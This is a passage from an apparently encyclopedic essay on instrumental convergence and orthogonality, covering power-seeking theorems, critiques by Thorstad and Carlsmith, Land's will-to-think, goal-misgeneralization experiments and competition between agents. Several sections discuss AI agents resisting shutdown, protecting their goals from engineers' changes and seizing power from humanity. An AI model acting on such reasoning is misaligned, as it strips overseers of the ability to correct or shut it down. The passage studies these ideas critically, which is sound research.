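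"Most" here means most of the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. If the rewards for the four towns are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements. The highest reward is on the right in 18 of them and on the left in 6. Turning this count into a probability requires assuming that all the arrangements are equally likely. The 3/4 in the example depends on this symmetry assumption too. If engineers had trained 90% of the robots to like A best, 90% would go left.

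In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while each room has several states that it can move between, so entering a room is the better choice under most arrangements of rewards. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them. They also conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their theorem doesn't establish this.

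Thorstad objects that we can learn little about what a particular agent will do from facts about shuffled rewards. He imagines having the chance to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If these values are shuffled among the four options, a crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 arrangements. That doesn't give Thorstad a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, because his values weren't assigned by shuffling.

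His other objection is to the theorem's reliance on counting states. Suppose an engineer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most ways of assigning rewards to states favour going there. So either engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will want. A defender could answer that an agent with a goal in the outside world, such as making paperclips, would see no value in Dreamland however many states it had. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

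### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to state what is right in the idea without assuming that agents collect rewards step by step. His agents maximise expected utility and may have any preferences over final outcomes. Like Turner and colleagues, he treats every reshuffling of an agent's utilities as equally likely. He also rules out no range of utilities in advance and assumes that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

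Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. For example, suppose someone builds a road from the junction to A, so that the right-hand road now leads to all four towns. Three-quarters of robots strictly prefer to go right. The rest want A, which they can reach either way, so half of them also go right, and the total going right is 7/8.

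Sometimes extra power expands an agent's options in every direction, as more money might if it improved the chances of success at anything. The agent can then improve on whatever lottery over outcomes it would have chosen before, by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney proves that a random agent will choose this kind of power with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

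These results give some support to Bostrom's list. An agent that stays alive can still do nothing, as a dead agent would, or it can do something else. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. But in practice, one option rarely includes everything its alternatives offer. For example, a career in politics may bring influence but rule out a quiet private life.

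Tarsney shows that giving a road more options doesn't always lead more agents to choose it. In one example, the left road gives a robot a 1/2 chance of ending up in town A, 1/3 in town B and 1/6 in town C. The right road offers a choice between two lotteries over the same towns, the first with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the second with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Robots that prefer A to B go left, while those that prefer B to A go right and choose the second lottery. No robot chooses the first lottery, so including it draws no more robots to the right road.

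He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving equal chances of the other three. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that is easy to please gives utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest, while an agent that is hard to please gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. Their expected utilities are as follows:

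| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind is more common.

The prediction is strongest when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and coming close is nearly as good. If an AI had a good chance of gaining such power, most possible goals would give it a reason to seek it, unless its other prospects were already excellent or seeking it had very large downsides. If the AI had to live among many rivals of similar strength, as people do, Tarsney thinks the argument might predict relatively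 little.

An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and are unwilling to give way.

### Random desires and small biases

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a superintelligent agent that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to develop new technology first, since that would delay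 the milk.

Gallow models an agent with random desires by drawing the value of each possible world independently from a symmetric distribution. In a one-off choice between any two acts with different expected consequences, these desires are equally likely to favour either act. This is consistent with the example of the fork, where an agent is as likely to prefer going to A over going to B as the reverse. Agents take the right-hand road more often only because three of the four possible plans begin with it.

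He does find three biases, meaning that an agent is more likely to choose some kinds of act than if it picked at random. Agents are biased towards acts that preserve their desires, leave them more choices later, and leave less to chance. The third bias arises because a gamble's value is an average of several random numbers, which is rarely very high or very low. Suppose an agent can have one outcome for certain or take either of two coin-flip gambles, each between two other outcomes. If all the outcomes' values come from the same normal distribution, the certain outcome is best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if the three options were equally likely to be best.

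A bias of that size falls far short of guaranteeing that agents will seek power. Two of the biases can also conflict, because a plan that keeps more choices open may leave more to chance. When a reader asked about a decision in which an agent could gain power early and use it later, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

Gallow's model also has a weakness, which is that it assumes an agent values each possible world independently. Most recognisable goals don't work this way. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million paperclips almost as much as a world with a million and one. A steel mill would make many of the worlds it likes more probable, so agents like this might want the mill much more often than the model suggests. Gallow has invited critics of his assumptions to say what probabilities they would use instead, which is fair because "most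 goals" has no definite meaning until someone says how to count them. Tarsney doesn't assume independence, but he can say much less about how strong the preference for power will be.

### From useful to catastrophic

Much of the interest in instrumental convergence comes from the fear that AI systems will take power from humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

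- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. If a savings account raises Ana's chance of buying a house from 40% to 41%, but prevents her from taking a course that would have raised it to 60%, it is unclear whether the account promotes her goal.

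Thorstad uses himself as an example to show that the second claim requires more than the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law. The third claim requires still more. Most people want to earn a salary, few would rob a bank to get rich, and very few would want to rule the world.

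A common reply is that AI systems may lack such scruples. Developers often reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want, so the system may learn something they didn't intend. In one case, a program rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen, but says they would have to be far worse to support the third claim. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would have the wrong goals without being a threat to anyone. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he complains that many arguments involve an agent wise enough to overpower humanity yet too foolish to grasp why it shouldn't.

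This complaint is less damaging than it sounds, because if the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent could understand exactly why people object to something and still not care. Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and says his opponents need to show that the motivation would be missing. He also reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That is some evidence that the model understood the objection, but a system's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

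Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on AI risk, agrees that having some reason to seek power is not enough to make an agent seek it. The agent must also make and carry out plans, care about the results of its actions, and look far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An agent that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to benefit from extra computers. Seeking power must also be better than the alternatives by the agent's own standards.

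He illustrates this last condition with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose she values her present life at 60, getting caught at 0 and a rich life on the run at 100, less 20 because she dislikes lying and stealing. The theft has an expected utility of 0.5 × 80 = 40, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 75%. If success were certain and she could get the money without doing anything she thought wrong, taking it would be worth 100 to her, compared with 60 for her present life.

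Carlsmith uses the same reasoning to explain why writers such as Bostrom expected trouble. They often had in mind an AI so capable that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an agent would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a method it didn't object to, so it would need only a slight preference for being in control to try. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that an AI could reach this position, but thinks people may well be able to prevent it.

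Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already made the related point that an AI unsure of winning a conflict has less reason to start one and more reason to cooperate. The disagreement is therefore largely about how easily an agent could succeed and how much it would value a world in which it never tried. Neither depends on its intelligence alone. Greater intelligence might make success easier, but a very intelligent agent might also face very intelligent rivals or be content with what it has.

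### Would an agent protect its goals?

A different objection applies only to goal preservation. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has. Suppose Ana saves for a house for years, then loses interest in owning one and spends the money on travel. She saved for the house while she wanted it, and the travel doesn't frustrate any goal she still has. She may have had poor reasons for the change, but that would be a fault in her choice of ends, and the argument for instrumental convergence concerns only the choice of means.

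Bostrom says that an agent has a "present instrumental reason" to prevent changes to its final goals, and the word "present" suggests a reply. Imagine a paperclip-making agent that must decide at noon whether to let an engineer change its goal at one o'clock. It expects to make a million paperclips if it refuses and a thousand if it agrees. At noon it still wants paperclips, so by agreeing it would fail to take an available means to a goal it has then.

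This reply works when an agent foresees a change and can prevent it, but the timing problem has more force when a change comes without warning. If Ana wakes up one day with no interest in houses, her new goals give her no reason to restore the old one. An agent might therefore resist an engineer and still drift from its original goal over many years, without ever making a mistake about means. Such drift would also weaken the argument for survival, because an agent's future self is less useful to its present goal if that self will want something else.

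### Shared means and different ends

Even if all the objections failed, and every highly intelligent agent gathered as much energy and computing power as it could, the agents would still use those resources very differently. One might make paperclips, another might calculate digits of pi, and a third might cure diseases. An agent that wants power only as a means will also give it up when that serves its goal better, as Ana hands over her savings when she finds the right house.

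Bostrom assumes that final goals may differ almost without limit, and asks what could be predicted about agents anyway. He would therefore expect agents to agree about means even if intelligence had no characteristic goal. Some writers go further and hold that the drives on Omohundro's list are the only real ends an intelligent agent can have. They need an additional argument for this, because the fact that resources are useful to agents with other goals is no reason to think those goals are absent.

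## Can a widely useful means become an end in itself?

Nick Land, whose defence of convergence partly prompted Taylor's obliqueness thesis, thinks that some widely useful means are the only real ends. In his blog post "Against Orthogonality", which Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land writes that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He names survival, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity among them, and elsewhere he ranks intelligence improving itself first. If Land is right, an intelligent agent could want paperclips for their own sake only temporarily, if at all.

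### Land's argument

According to Land, supporters of the orthogonality thesis think of intelligence as a tool for serving values that come from outside it. He thinks values grow out of whatever agents must do to achieve anything at all. Nature, he writes, has never produced a final value except "through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy means overgrowth. For example, a taste for sweet things helped our ancestors find energy-rich food, and many people now pursue sweetness to the point of harming their health.

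In another post, "Monkey Business", Land sees the same reversal in modern economies. People developed tools and markets to meet their needs, but accumulating resources then became a purpose in its own right. Aristotle regarded this sort of reversal as a mistake, while Land thinks resisting it amounts to defending stupidity.

Land makes his case in short, polemical posts, many of which appear in the book *Xenosystems* (2024), and he doesn't set it out in steps. One way to reconstruct it is as follows:

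1. Every final goal in nature began as a means and then outgrew the end it served.
2. Final goals have no source outside nature.
3. Omohundro's drives are the most basic means, because almost every other goal depends on them.
4. These drives are therefore the only real purposes, and all other goals are offshoots of them.
5. Intelligence helps an agent to use every other means, so improving it is the deepest drive.
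6. An agent intelligent enough to examine its goals will discard the offshoots and keep the desire to think better, which Land calls the will-to-think.
7. Intelligence therefore tends towards a single ultimate goal, which is more intelligence.

Land also claims that agents without this goal would lose out to agents that have it, but that is a separate argument about competition.

Land's conclusion is a form of final convergence, which Taylor rejects in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Taylor's main reason is that the usual theory of ideal rationality doesn't specify a utility function, so two agents could meet all its requirements and still want different things. Land could answer that the usual theory is incomplete because it doesn't address where an agent's utility function comes from or whether that function would survive scrutiny. His argument therefore depends on his own account of where goals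 come from.

### How people come to love a means

Long before Land, John Stuart Mill described how a means can turn into an end within one person's life. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says money is originally no more desirable than a "heap of glittering pebbles", since it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people come to want money for itself, and may want to possess it more than they want to use it. Mill explains this by association. Money comes before so many pleasures that the thought of having it becomes pleasant too. Ana might enjoy watching her house fund grow for so many years that she can't bear to spend it when the right house comes up for sale. She would then want money for its own sake, as Ben does.

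Mill says much the same about power and fame. Both give some pleasure directly, but he thinks they attract people most strongly because they help in getting other things. If association works as Mill thought, widely useful means may be especially likely to become ends, because they have more chances to become linked with pleasure. Money has far more of these chances than a key that opens one cupboard, so we should expect more people to love money for its own sake.

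However, Mill discussed money to explain virtue. He thought people first value honesty, for example, because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and can then come to value it for itself. So the process that produces misers also produces people who would keep a promise even when doing so would harm them greatly. In Mill's account, happiness is still the miser's ultimate end, and money has become part of that happiness.

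In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that an adult's motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it. He called this "functional autonomy". One of his examples is a sailor who learns to love the sea while earning a living on it. Years later he is a rich banker with no need of a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Allport compared the earlier motive to the seed a tree grew from, which no longer feeds it.

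It can be hard to tell whether a means has become an end. Taylor points out that people can switch between calling selfishness and altruism their ultimate value while behaving much as before. The best test is to take away the means' original use and see whether the person still pursues it. The sailor's longing passes this test. A banker who keeps making money after he has enough to live on may not, because he may have found a new use for it, such as impressing other bankers.

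### The agent that collected keys

Researchers can run this test directly on AI systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to move through mazes containing keys and locked chests. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and was worth picking up.

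The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, an agent needs only three of the keys. But the trained agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing and delayed its rewards. It could still navigate well, but it used that skill for something other than what the reward was for. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

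Langosco and colleagues suggest that training often produces substitute goals because they are simpler than the intended goal or give the agent more frequent feedback. They also caution that more than one goal may fit an agent's behavior. The experiment does not show that the agent first wanted chests and later came to want keys for their own sake, as Mill's miser came to love money. Going after every key was a good policy throughout its training, so the agent may never have represented keys as a means to anything.

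*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case. Agents gained a point for each apple they collected and lost one whenever a monster ran into them, and they could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters and learned when shields were useful. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

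This remedy may fail if revealing situations are rare. Suppose each maze gives a score between 0 and 1, and an agent that only cares about keys does badly in just 1% of the training mazes. Its average score can be at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best, training may never correct the mistake. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result. They also studied a method that keeps searching for situations where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, and trains it on those. In theory, an ideal version of the method keeps the agent close to the intended goal in any situation the search covers. In their experiments, existing versions made misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate it.

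More recent language-model agents show a milder version of the problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a simple grid maze that reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked its path. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour. The agent may have taken the key as a clue about its task rather than wanting it, because language models learn from stories and games in which a key nearly always matters.

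Means can also become ends when one agent learns its goals from another. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may eat them as a means to something else, and the paper argues that common methods of learning people's goals from their behaviour don't distinguish these cases. It also shows that, in some environments, an assistant that treats a person's means as ends can produce very bad outcomes. An assistant that learned from Ana's years of saving might keep saving her money after she found the house she wanted.

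This may be the most likely way for an AI to acquire wealth as a final goal, since almost everyone it observed would be trying to get money, whatever they wanted it for. But the goal would come from misunderstanding people, and a system that understood them better would be less likely to make that mistake. Land's argument, by contrast, implies that greater intelligence should strengthen such goals.

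### Where an end came from

Land's claim that natural goals began as means is plausible, and Pollack accepts that it may be true. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that humans care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. But "means" is used more loosely here than in Mill. The miser once wanted money to buy things, whereas natural selection has no aims, and our ancestors did not start loving in order to have grandchildren. Some goals may also be by-products that never helped anyone survive. Biologists still disagree about whether the enjoyment of music is one of these.

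Even if every final goal began as a means, this wouldn't tell us what those goals are now. Suppose friendship evolved because allies shared food and protected one another. A woman may still visit an old friend who has dementia, no longer recognises her and can never return a favour. She knows this and visits because she wants him to have company. That isn't a desire for allies, even if friendship evolved to provide them.

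The philosopher Reza Negarestani raises a similar objection in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic published by Triple Ampersand. He accepts that hunting and being hunted probably helped to produce abilities such as deception and anticipating how a target will move. But he calls it "a philosophical sleight of hand" to treat this origin as the essence of thought. People may have first learned to count to keep track of sheep, for example, but a proof about prime numbers has nothing to do with sheep. He argues that reasoning has standards that people can criticise and correct in public, and that winning a fight does not show that anyone has met them.

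The process Land describes has also given people many ends, including friendship, craftsmanship, a longing for the sea and the miser's love of gold. If the only final goals in nature are means that became ends, then these are final goals too, and most of them are not on Omohundro's list. Land would have to show that they are still forms of survival, efficiency or resource acquisition. Allport's theory that a motive can become independent of its original purpose suggests otherwise.

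Pollack draws a different conclusion from Land's premises. He doubts that Land can know there are no purposes beyond nature. But if there are none, Pollack says, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, such as loving his neighbour or helping human societies to be healthy and happy. The absence of such purposes would give him no special reason to choose intelligence as his goal.

### Would an intelligent agent promote its means?

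An agent that knows it wants something only as a means has no obvious reason to start wanting it for its own sake. Suppose an agent that cares only about opening chests has six minutes in a maze with six keys and three chests. Picking up a key or opening a chest takes one minute. If the agent treats keys as a means, it can collect three and open all three chests, but if it collects all six keys first, it will have no time left to open any. An agent that foresaw this would refuse to start valuing keys for their own sake, because it currently cares only about chests and the change would leave all three unopened.

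This is the argument for goal preservation, which Land's examples of the drives leave out. If an agent had all of Omohundro's drives, the drive to preserve its goals would lead it to resist the change Land expects.

Agents with limited time or ability may be an exception. Someone who loves running will probably exercise more reliably than someone who has to weigh the health benefits every cold morning. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better at their true goal if they learn to pursue a substitute. A sensible agent might therefore cultivate a love of some means on purpose, because it couldn't work everything out afresh each time. A more intelligent agent could work out more, so it should need fewer substitutes, although no real agent could do without shortcuts altogether.

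A means might also take over without the agent's approval. Taylor notes that when a program runs a very large search for useful subprograms, it may find one that is a better agent than the program itself and that takes control. A planning component, for example, might begin to steer the whole system towards its own aims. The means would then have displaced the end, which is a reason to doubt that designers can store a goal in one part of a powerful AI and expect the rest to serve it. The new aim could be more intelligence, or something as narrow as the goal it displaced.

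### The will-to-think

Land could reply that a simple agent may protect its goals, but a truly intelligent one will examine everything about itself, including what it wants. It will notice that its fixed goals are accidents of evolution or training. In his post "Stupid Monsters", he ridicules the idea of a superintelligence that never examines its goals and goes on making paperclips. In another post, he writes that intelligence, "to become anything, has to be a value for itself".

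Land develops the point through a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the usual version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die, which illustrates why agents protect their goals. Land replaces this with a pill that would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might also change what he wants, in ways he could understand only after taking it. Wanting this pill is the will-to-think. Land asks whether there is anything "we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing, and argues that anyone who says yes contradicts themselves.

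In this question, intelligence serves as a guide, and a guide is a means. A hiker may trust a map more than her own memory without wanting maps for their own sake. Gandhi might take the pill for similar reasons. Suppose he expects to save 100 lives without it. With it, he expects to save 1,000 if he still cares about saving lives and none if he doesn't. If lives saved are all he cares about, he should take the pill if the chance that he will still care is above 10%. Whether he takes it or refuses, he would be acting on the goal he already has. He could also look for a safer pill, or first try to learn how the changes happen.

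Land adds that we can't consider whether to follow the will-to-think without already thinking. This is true, but it shows only that we need to think to make the decision, not that thinking is our ultimate goal. Someone deciding whether to give up reading might likewise read a book on the question just to help them decide.

Reflection changes what people want. Taylor observes that when people think, they often notice similarities between cases they had treated differently, and then adjust their values to be more consistent. For example, someone might realise that they have been treating two equally good bets differently because of how each was described. She doubts that all such changes are new beliefs about how to achieve fixed goals. If she is right, an agent that wanted to make paperclips might well stop wanting to if it thought for long enough.

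But an agent will discard a goal for being arbitrary only if it already prefers goals that aren't arbitrary. Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon applies here too. If the agent's sole standard is the number of paperclips, learning that this goal came from a careless engineer gives it no reason to stop making them. If it also cares about consistency, or about having goals it can justify, it may change its mind. The goals it ends up with will then depend partly on those other standards, which may differ from one agent to another.

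If, as Land argues, every final goal in nature began as a means, then so did the will-to-think. An agent that rejected its other goals because of this history would have to reject the will-to-think too. Land might answer that the will-to-think is different because the agent needs intelligence to reject the other goals. But needing something for a task doesn't make it the purpose of the task, as with the light a court needs to read evidence.

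None of this rules out an agent whose ultimate goal is to become more intelligent. Some people come close to having this goal, and an engineer might build an AI that had it. Such agents could still disagree about what to do. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many kinds of situation, somebody has to decide which situations count and how much. One agent might want to become a single enormous mind that proves theorems, while another might want a galaxy of separate minds that argue.

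## Would competition leave only agents that seek growth and control?

Even if thinking would never lead a paperclip maker to seek intelligence instead, competition might eliminate the paperclip maker. Land believes it would, and this argument doesn't require any agent to change its goals. Agents could start with any final goals, and selection would favour those that put the most into surviving and growing, until they held nearly everything.

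Anthony Berglas makes a strong version of the argument in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a blog post with extracts from a book he was writing. Bostrom treats survival as a means to goals such as making paperclips. Berglas reverses this and says every agent has one "super goal", to exist. In his view, an AI makes paperclips only because its owners would otherwise turn it off, much as an apple tree survives because people look after it for its fruit.

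Berglas then imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers that people no longer control. An error deletes the paperclip goal from one of the AIs. That AI no longer spends resources on making paperclips, so it gets better at existing and eventually displaces the others. He compares an AI's original goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a long time but won't right itself once it falls.

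Apple trees are common because their fruit is juicy, but an apple tree doesn't want anything. One reader replied to Berglas that the chess program Deep Blue had no goal of existing in the ordinary sense, and that engineers could build an AI to finish a task and then shut itself down. The story of the faulty paperclip maker is more serious because it describes how agents that actually want paperclips might disappear.

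### Three agents over fifty years

Suppose three agents start with $1 million each, and whatever they invest grows by 20% a year. Spender wants paperclips, so at the start of each year it spends 10% of its capital on making them and invests the rest. Grower wants only to grow, so it invests everything. Spender's capital grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 a year and Grower's by 1.2. After 50 years, Grower has (1.2/1.08)^50, or about 194, times as much as Spender. Saver also wants paperclips, but postpones all its spending.

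| | Capital after 50 years | Spent on paperclips so far |
|---|---|---|
| Spender | $47 million | $57 million |
| Grower | $9.1 billion | $0 |
| Saver | $9.1 billion | $0 |

Spender is still 47 times richer than when it started. Falling behind will ruin it only if the agents need something limited, such as land or energy, or if Grower uses its wealth to attack.

Saver has kept up with Grower without giving up its goal. If it now spends all its money on paperclips, and they cost the same as before, it will get nearly 90 times as many as Spender would have made in total if it also spent all its remaining money.

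The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, makes the comparison exact:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the factor by which its bearer grows, a bar marks an average, and Δz is any change in the trait as it passes from one period to the next. We can treat each dollar as an individual, with z equal to 1 if its owner ultimately wants paperclips and 0 if not. If we assume for now that nobody's goal changes, the last term is zero.

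With only Spender and Grower, the covariance of w and z is −0.03 and the average growth factor is 1.14, so the paperclip lover's share of capital falls by 0.03/1.14 in the first year, from 50% to 47.4%. With only Saver and Grower, both grow at the same rate, so the covariance is zero and the share stays at 50% for as long as Saver waits. Selection acts on what agents do, so it doesn't favor either of two agents that do the same things for different reasons.

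Saver does have to be patient. Waiting a year turns 100 paperclips into 120, so it will wait only if it values a paperclip next year at least about 83% as much as one today. Readers of Berglas's post also pointed out that an impatient paperclip maker may lose to a rival that can delay gratification. This kind of competition favours patience, but an agent can pursue almost any goal patiently.

Saver might never make a paperclip if waiting were always better, but the number of galaxies it could claim is limited, because the expansion of space is carrying distant ones out of reach of any possible spacecraft. Once agents have claimed all the galaxies they can reach, hurrying gains nothing, and Saver can start making paperclips. Some writers on space settlement therefore expect agents with other goals to spread almost as fast as agents that only want to spread. A spacecraft that could build copies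 of itself would need a vast library of designs and maps anyway, and an instruction to make something worthwhile after the spreading is finished would add almost nothing to its weight.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Agents with good values may have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. This is roughly the assumption in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), as Carlsmith explains it in his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" For example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maker would, and behave differently only when using them. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games where an extra move can never hurt, such as noughts and crosses. In these games the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and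 then use the same strategy.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. He worries mainly about "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something would be reluctant to do the same.

Suppose a paperclip maker and a locust each own half a galaxy and are racing for a second one. Each burns some of what it owns, and gets a share of the new galaxy in proportion to how much it burns. The locust burns its whole half. If the paperclip maker burns an amount c, it ends up with

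0.5 − c + c/(c + 0.5)

galaxies to turn into paperclips. This is greatest when c is about 0.21, which leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy, half from its old territory and half from the new. The locust takes 71% of the new galaxy. The paperclip maker could burn everything too and get an equal share, but then it would have only 0.5 of a galaxy, so it is better off letting the locust pull ahead.

Two paperclip makers in the same position would each burn 0.25 and end up with 0.75. If they agreed to burn nothing and share the new galaxy equally, each would have 1. A locust has no interest in such a deal, because it wants to burn resources. Carlsmith therefore treats this problem as harder than an ordinary arms race, where everyone would prefer to stop.

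The result depends on the new galaxy being the last one. If many more were to come, the paperclip maker would have reason to burn more now. The result also depends on how much speed the extra fuel buys. A ship travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light needs about three and a half times the kinetic energy of one travelling at 99%, and arrives less than 1% sooner. If those who arrive first can defend their territory using few resources, locusts may gain little by hurrying. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought that about 80% likely, but did not fully answer others who asked why.

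Copying can also fail because an agent cares about what a strategy would put at risk. Suppose an altruist and an egoist are racing to build a powerful technology. The altruist values its own win at 3, the egoist's win at 2, and a disaster that destroys them both at 0. The egoist values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. In a fair race, each has a 50% chance of winning. An agent that cuts corners has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster.

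Cutting corners is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the egoist and a fair race is worth 1.5, so the egoist will cut corners. The altruist knows this and moves first. Giving up is worth 2 to the altruist, more than cutting corners first (1.8) or racing on (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), so the altruist gives up.

Carlsmith lists several other handicaps. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, or may have vulnerable humans to protect. It may use resources to ensure that its descendants share its values, while a rival doesn't care what its descendants want. Most of these are handicaps for good agents, and competition that selected against them would favour ruthlessness. A paperclip maker can be as ruthless as any other agent, so it is at a disadvantage only when winning would use up the resources it wants for paperclips, or when keeping its goal takes a lot of resources.

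### The running cost of a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay that draws on Land, argues that keeping a goal takes a lot of resources. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't make agents kind to humans. But it claims that when self-improving agents compete in complex environments, those whose goals directly involve becoming more intelligent have an advantage.

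A paperclip maker must preserve its idea of a paperclip as its picture of the world changes, and keep working out how that idea applies to whatever the world turns out to consist of. It must also reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. According to the essay, an agent with this burden may lose to one that seeks power directly if the competition is ruthless.

Even a tiny burden could decide the competition if it lasted long enough. If it cost a paperclip maker 0.1% of its capital each year, a rival without the burden would be only 5% richer after 50 years, but about 22,000 times richer after 10,000 years.

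It isn't clear that this disadvantage has to last, however. Saver doesn't need to work out exactly what counts as a paperclip while it is gathering energy and computers. It could store a definition and some examples, and settle the hard cases after the competition ends. An agent that seeks intelligence would have translation problems too, because as its picture of the world changes, it must decide what counts as greater intelligence and which future systems count as itself.

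In *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor describes some evidence that an agent is at a disadvantage if it wants only its final goal. Engineers could try to train an AI to beat the video game Minecraft by rewarding it only for winning, but in practice this fails. The agent is much more likely to win if they also reward useful steps such as exploring and finding resources. Wanting the means for their own sake can therefore help an agent that is still learning, as with the substitute goals that Langosco and colleagues discuss. But an agent that already understood the game could explore because it wanted to win, so the example is better evidence of a disadvantage for beginners than of a permanent one for highly intelligent agents.

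The 2026 essay names two results that would count against its argument. One would be that capable AI systems keep exactly the goals they acquired in training even when their understanding of the world changes greatly. The other would be that agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.

The agents that grow the most also need not be the most intelligent. One reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. If small programs could copy themselves with almost no resources and take useful parts from their rivals, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat a few highly intelligent ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with humans for the universe, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

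Other critics note that thinking uses energy, so selection works against any intelligence that uses more energy than it helps obtain. For a long time, greater intelligence may more than make up for its energy use by opening up new sources. If agents eventually discover everything worth discovering, the best competitor may be the simplest machine that can still spread. When a listener asked Carlsmith whether locusts would have to be intelligent, he said they would need to build spaceships and probably outwit rivals, but conceded that something more like a blight could spread too. Selection for growth could therefore produce intelligent agents in some conditions and remove them in others.

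### Would selection act on AI systems?

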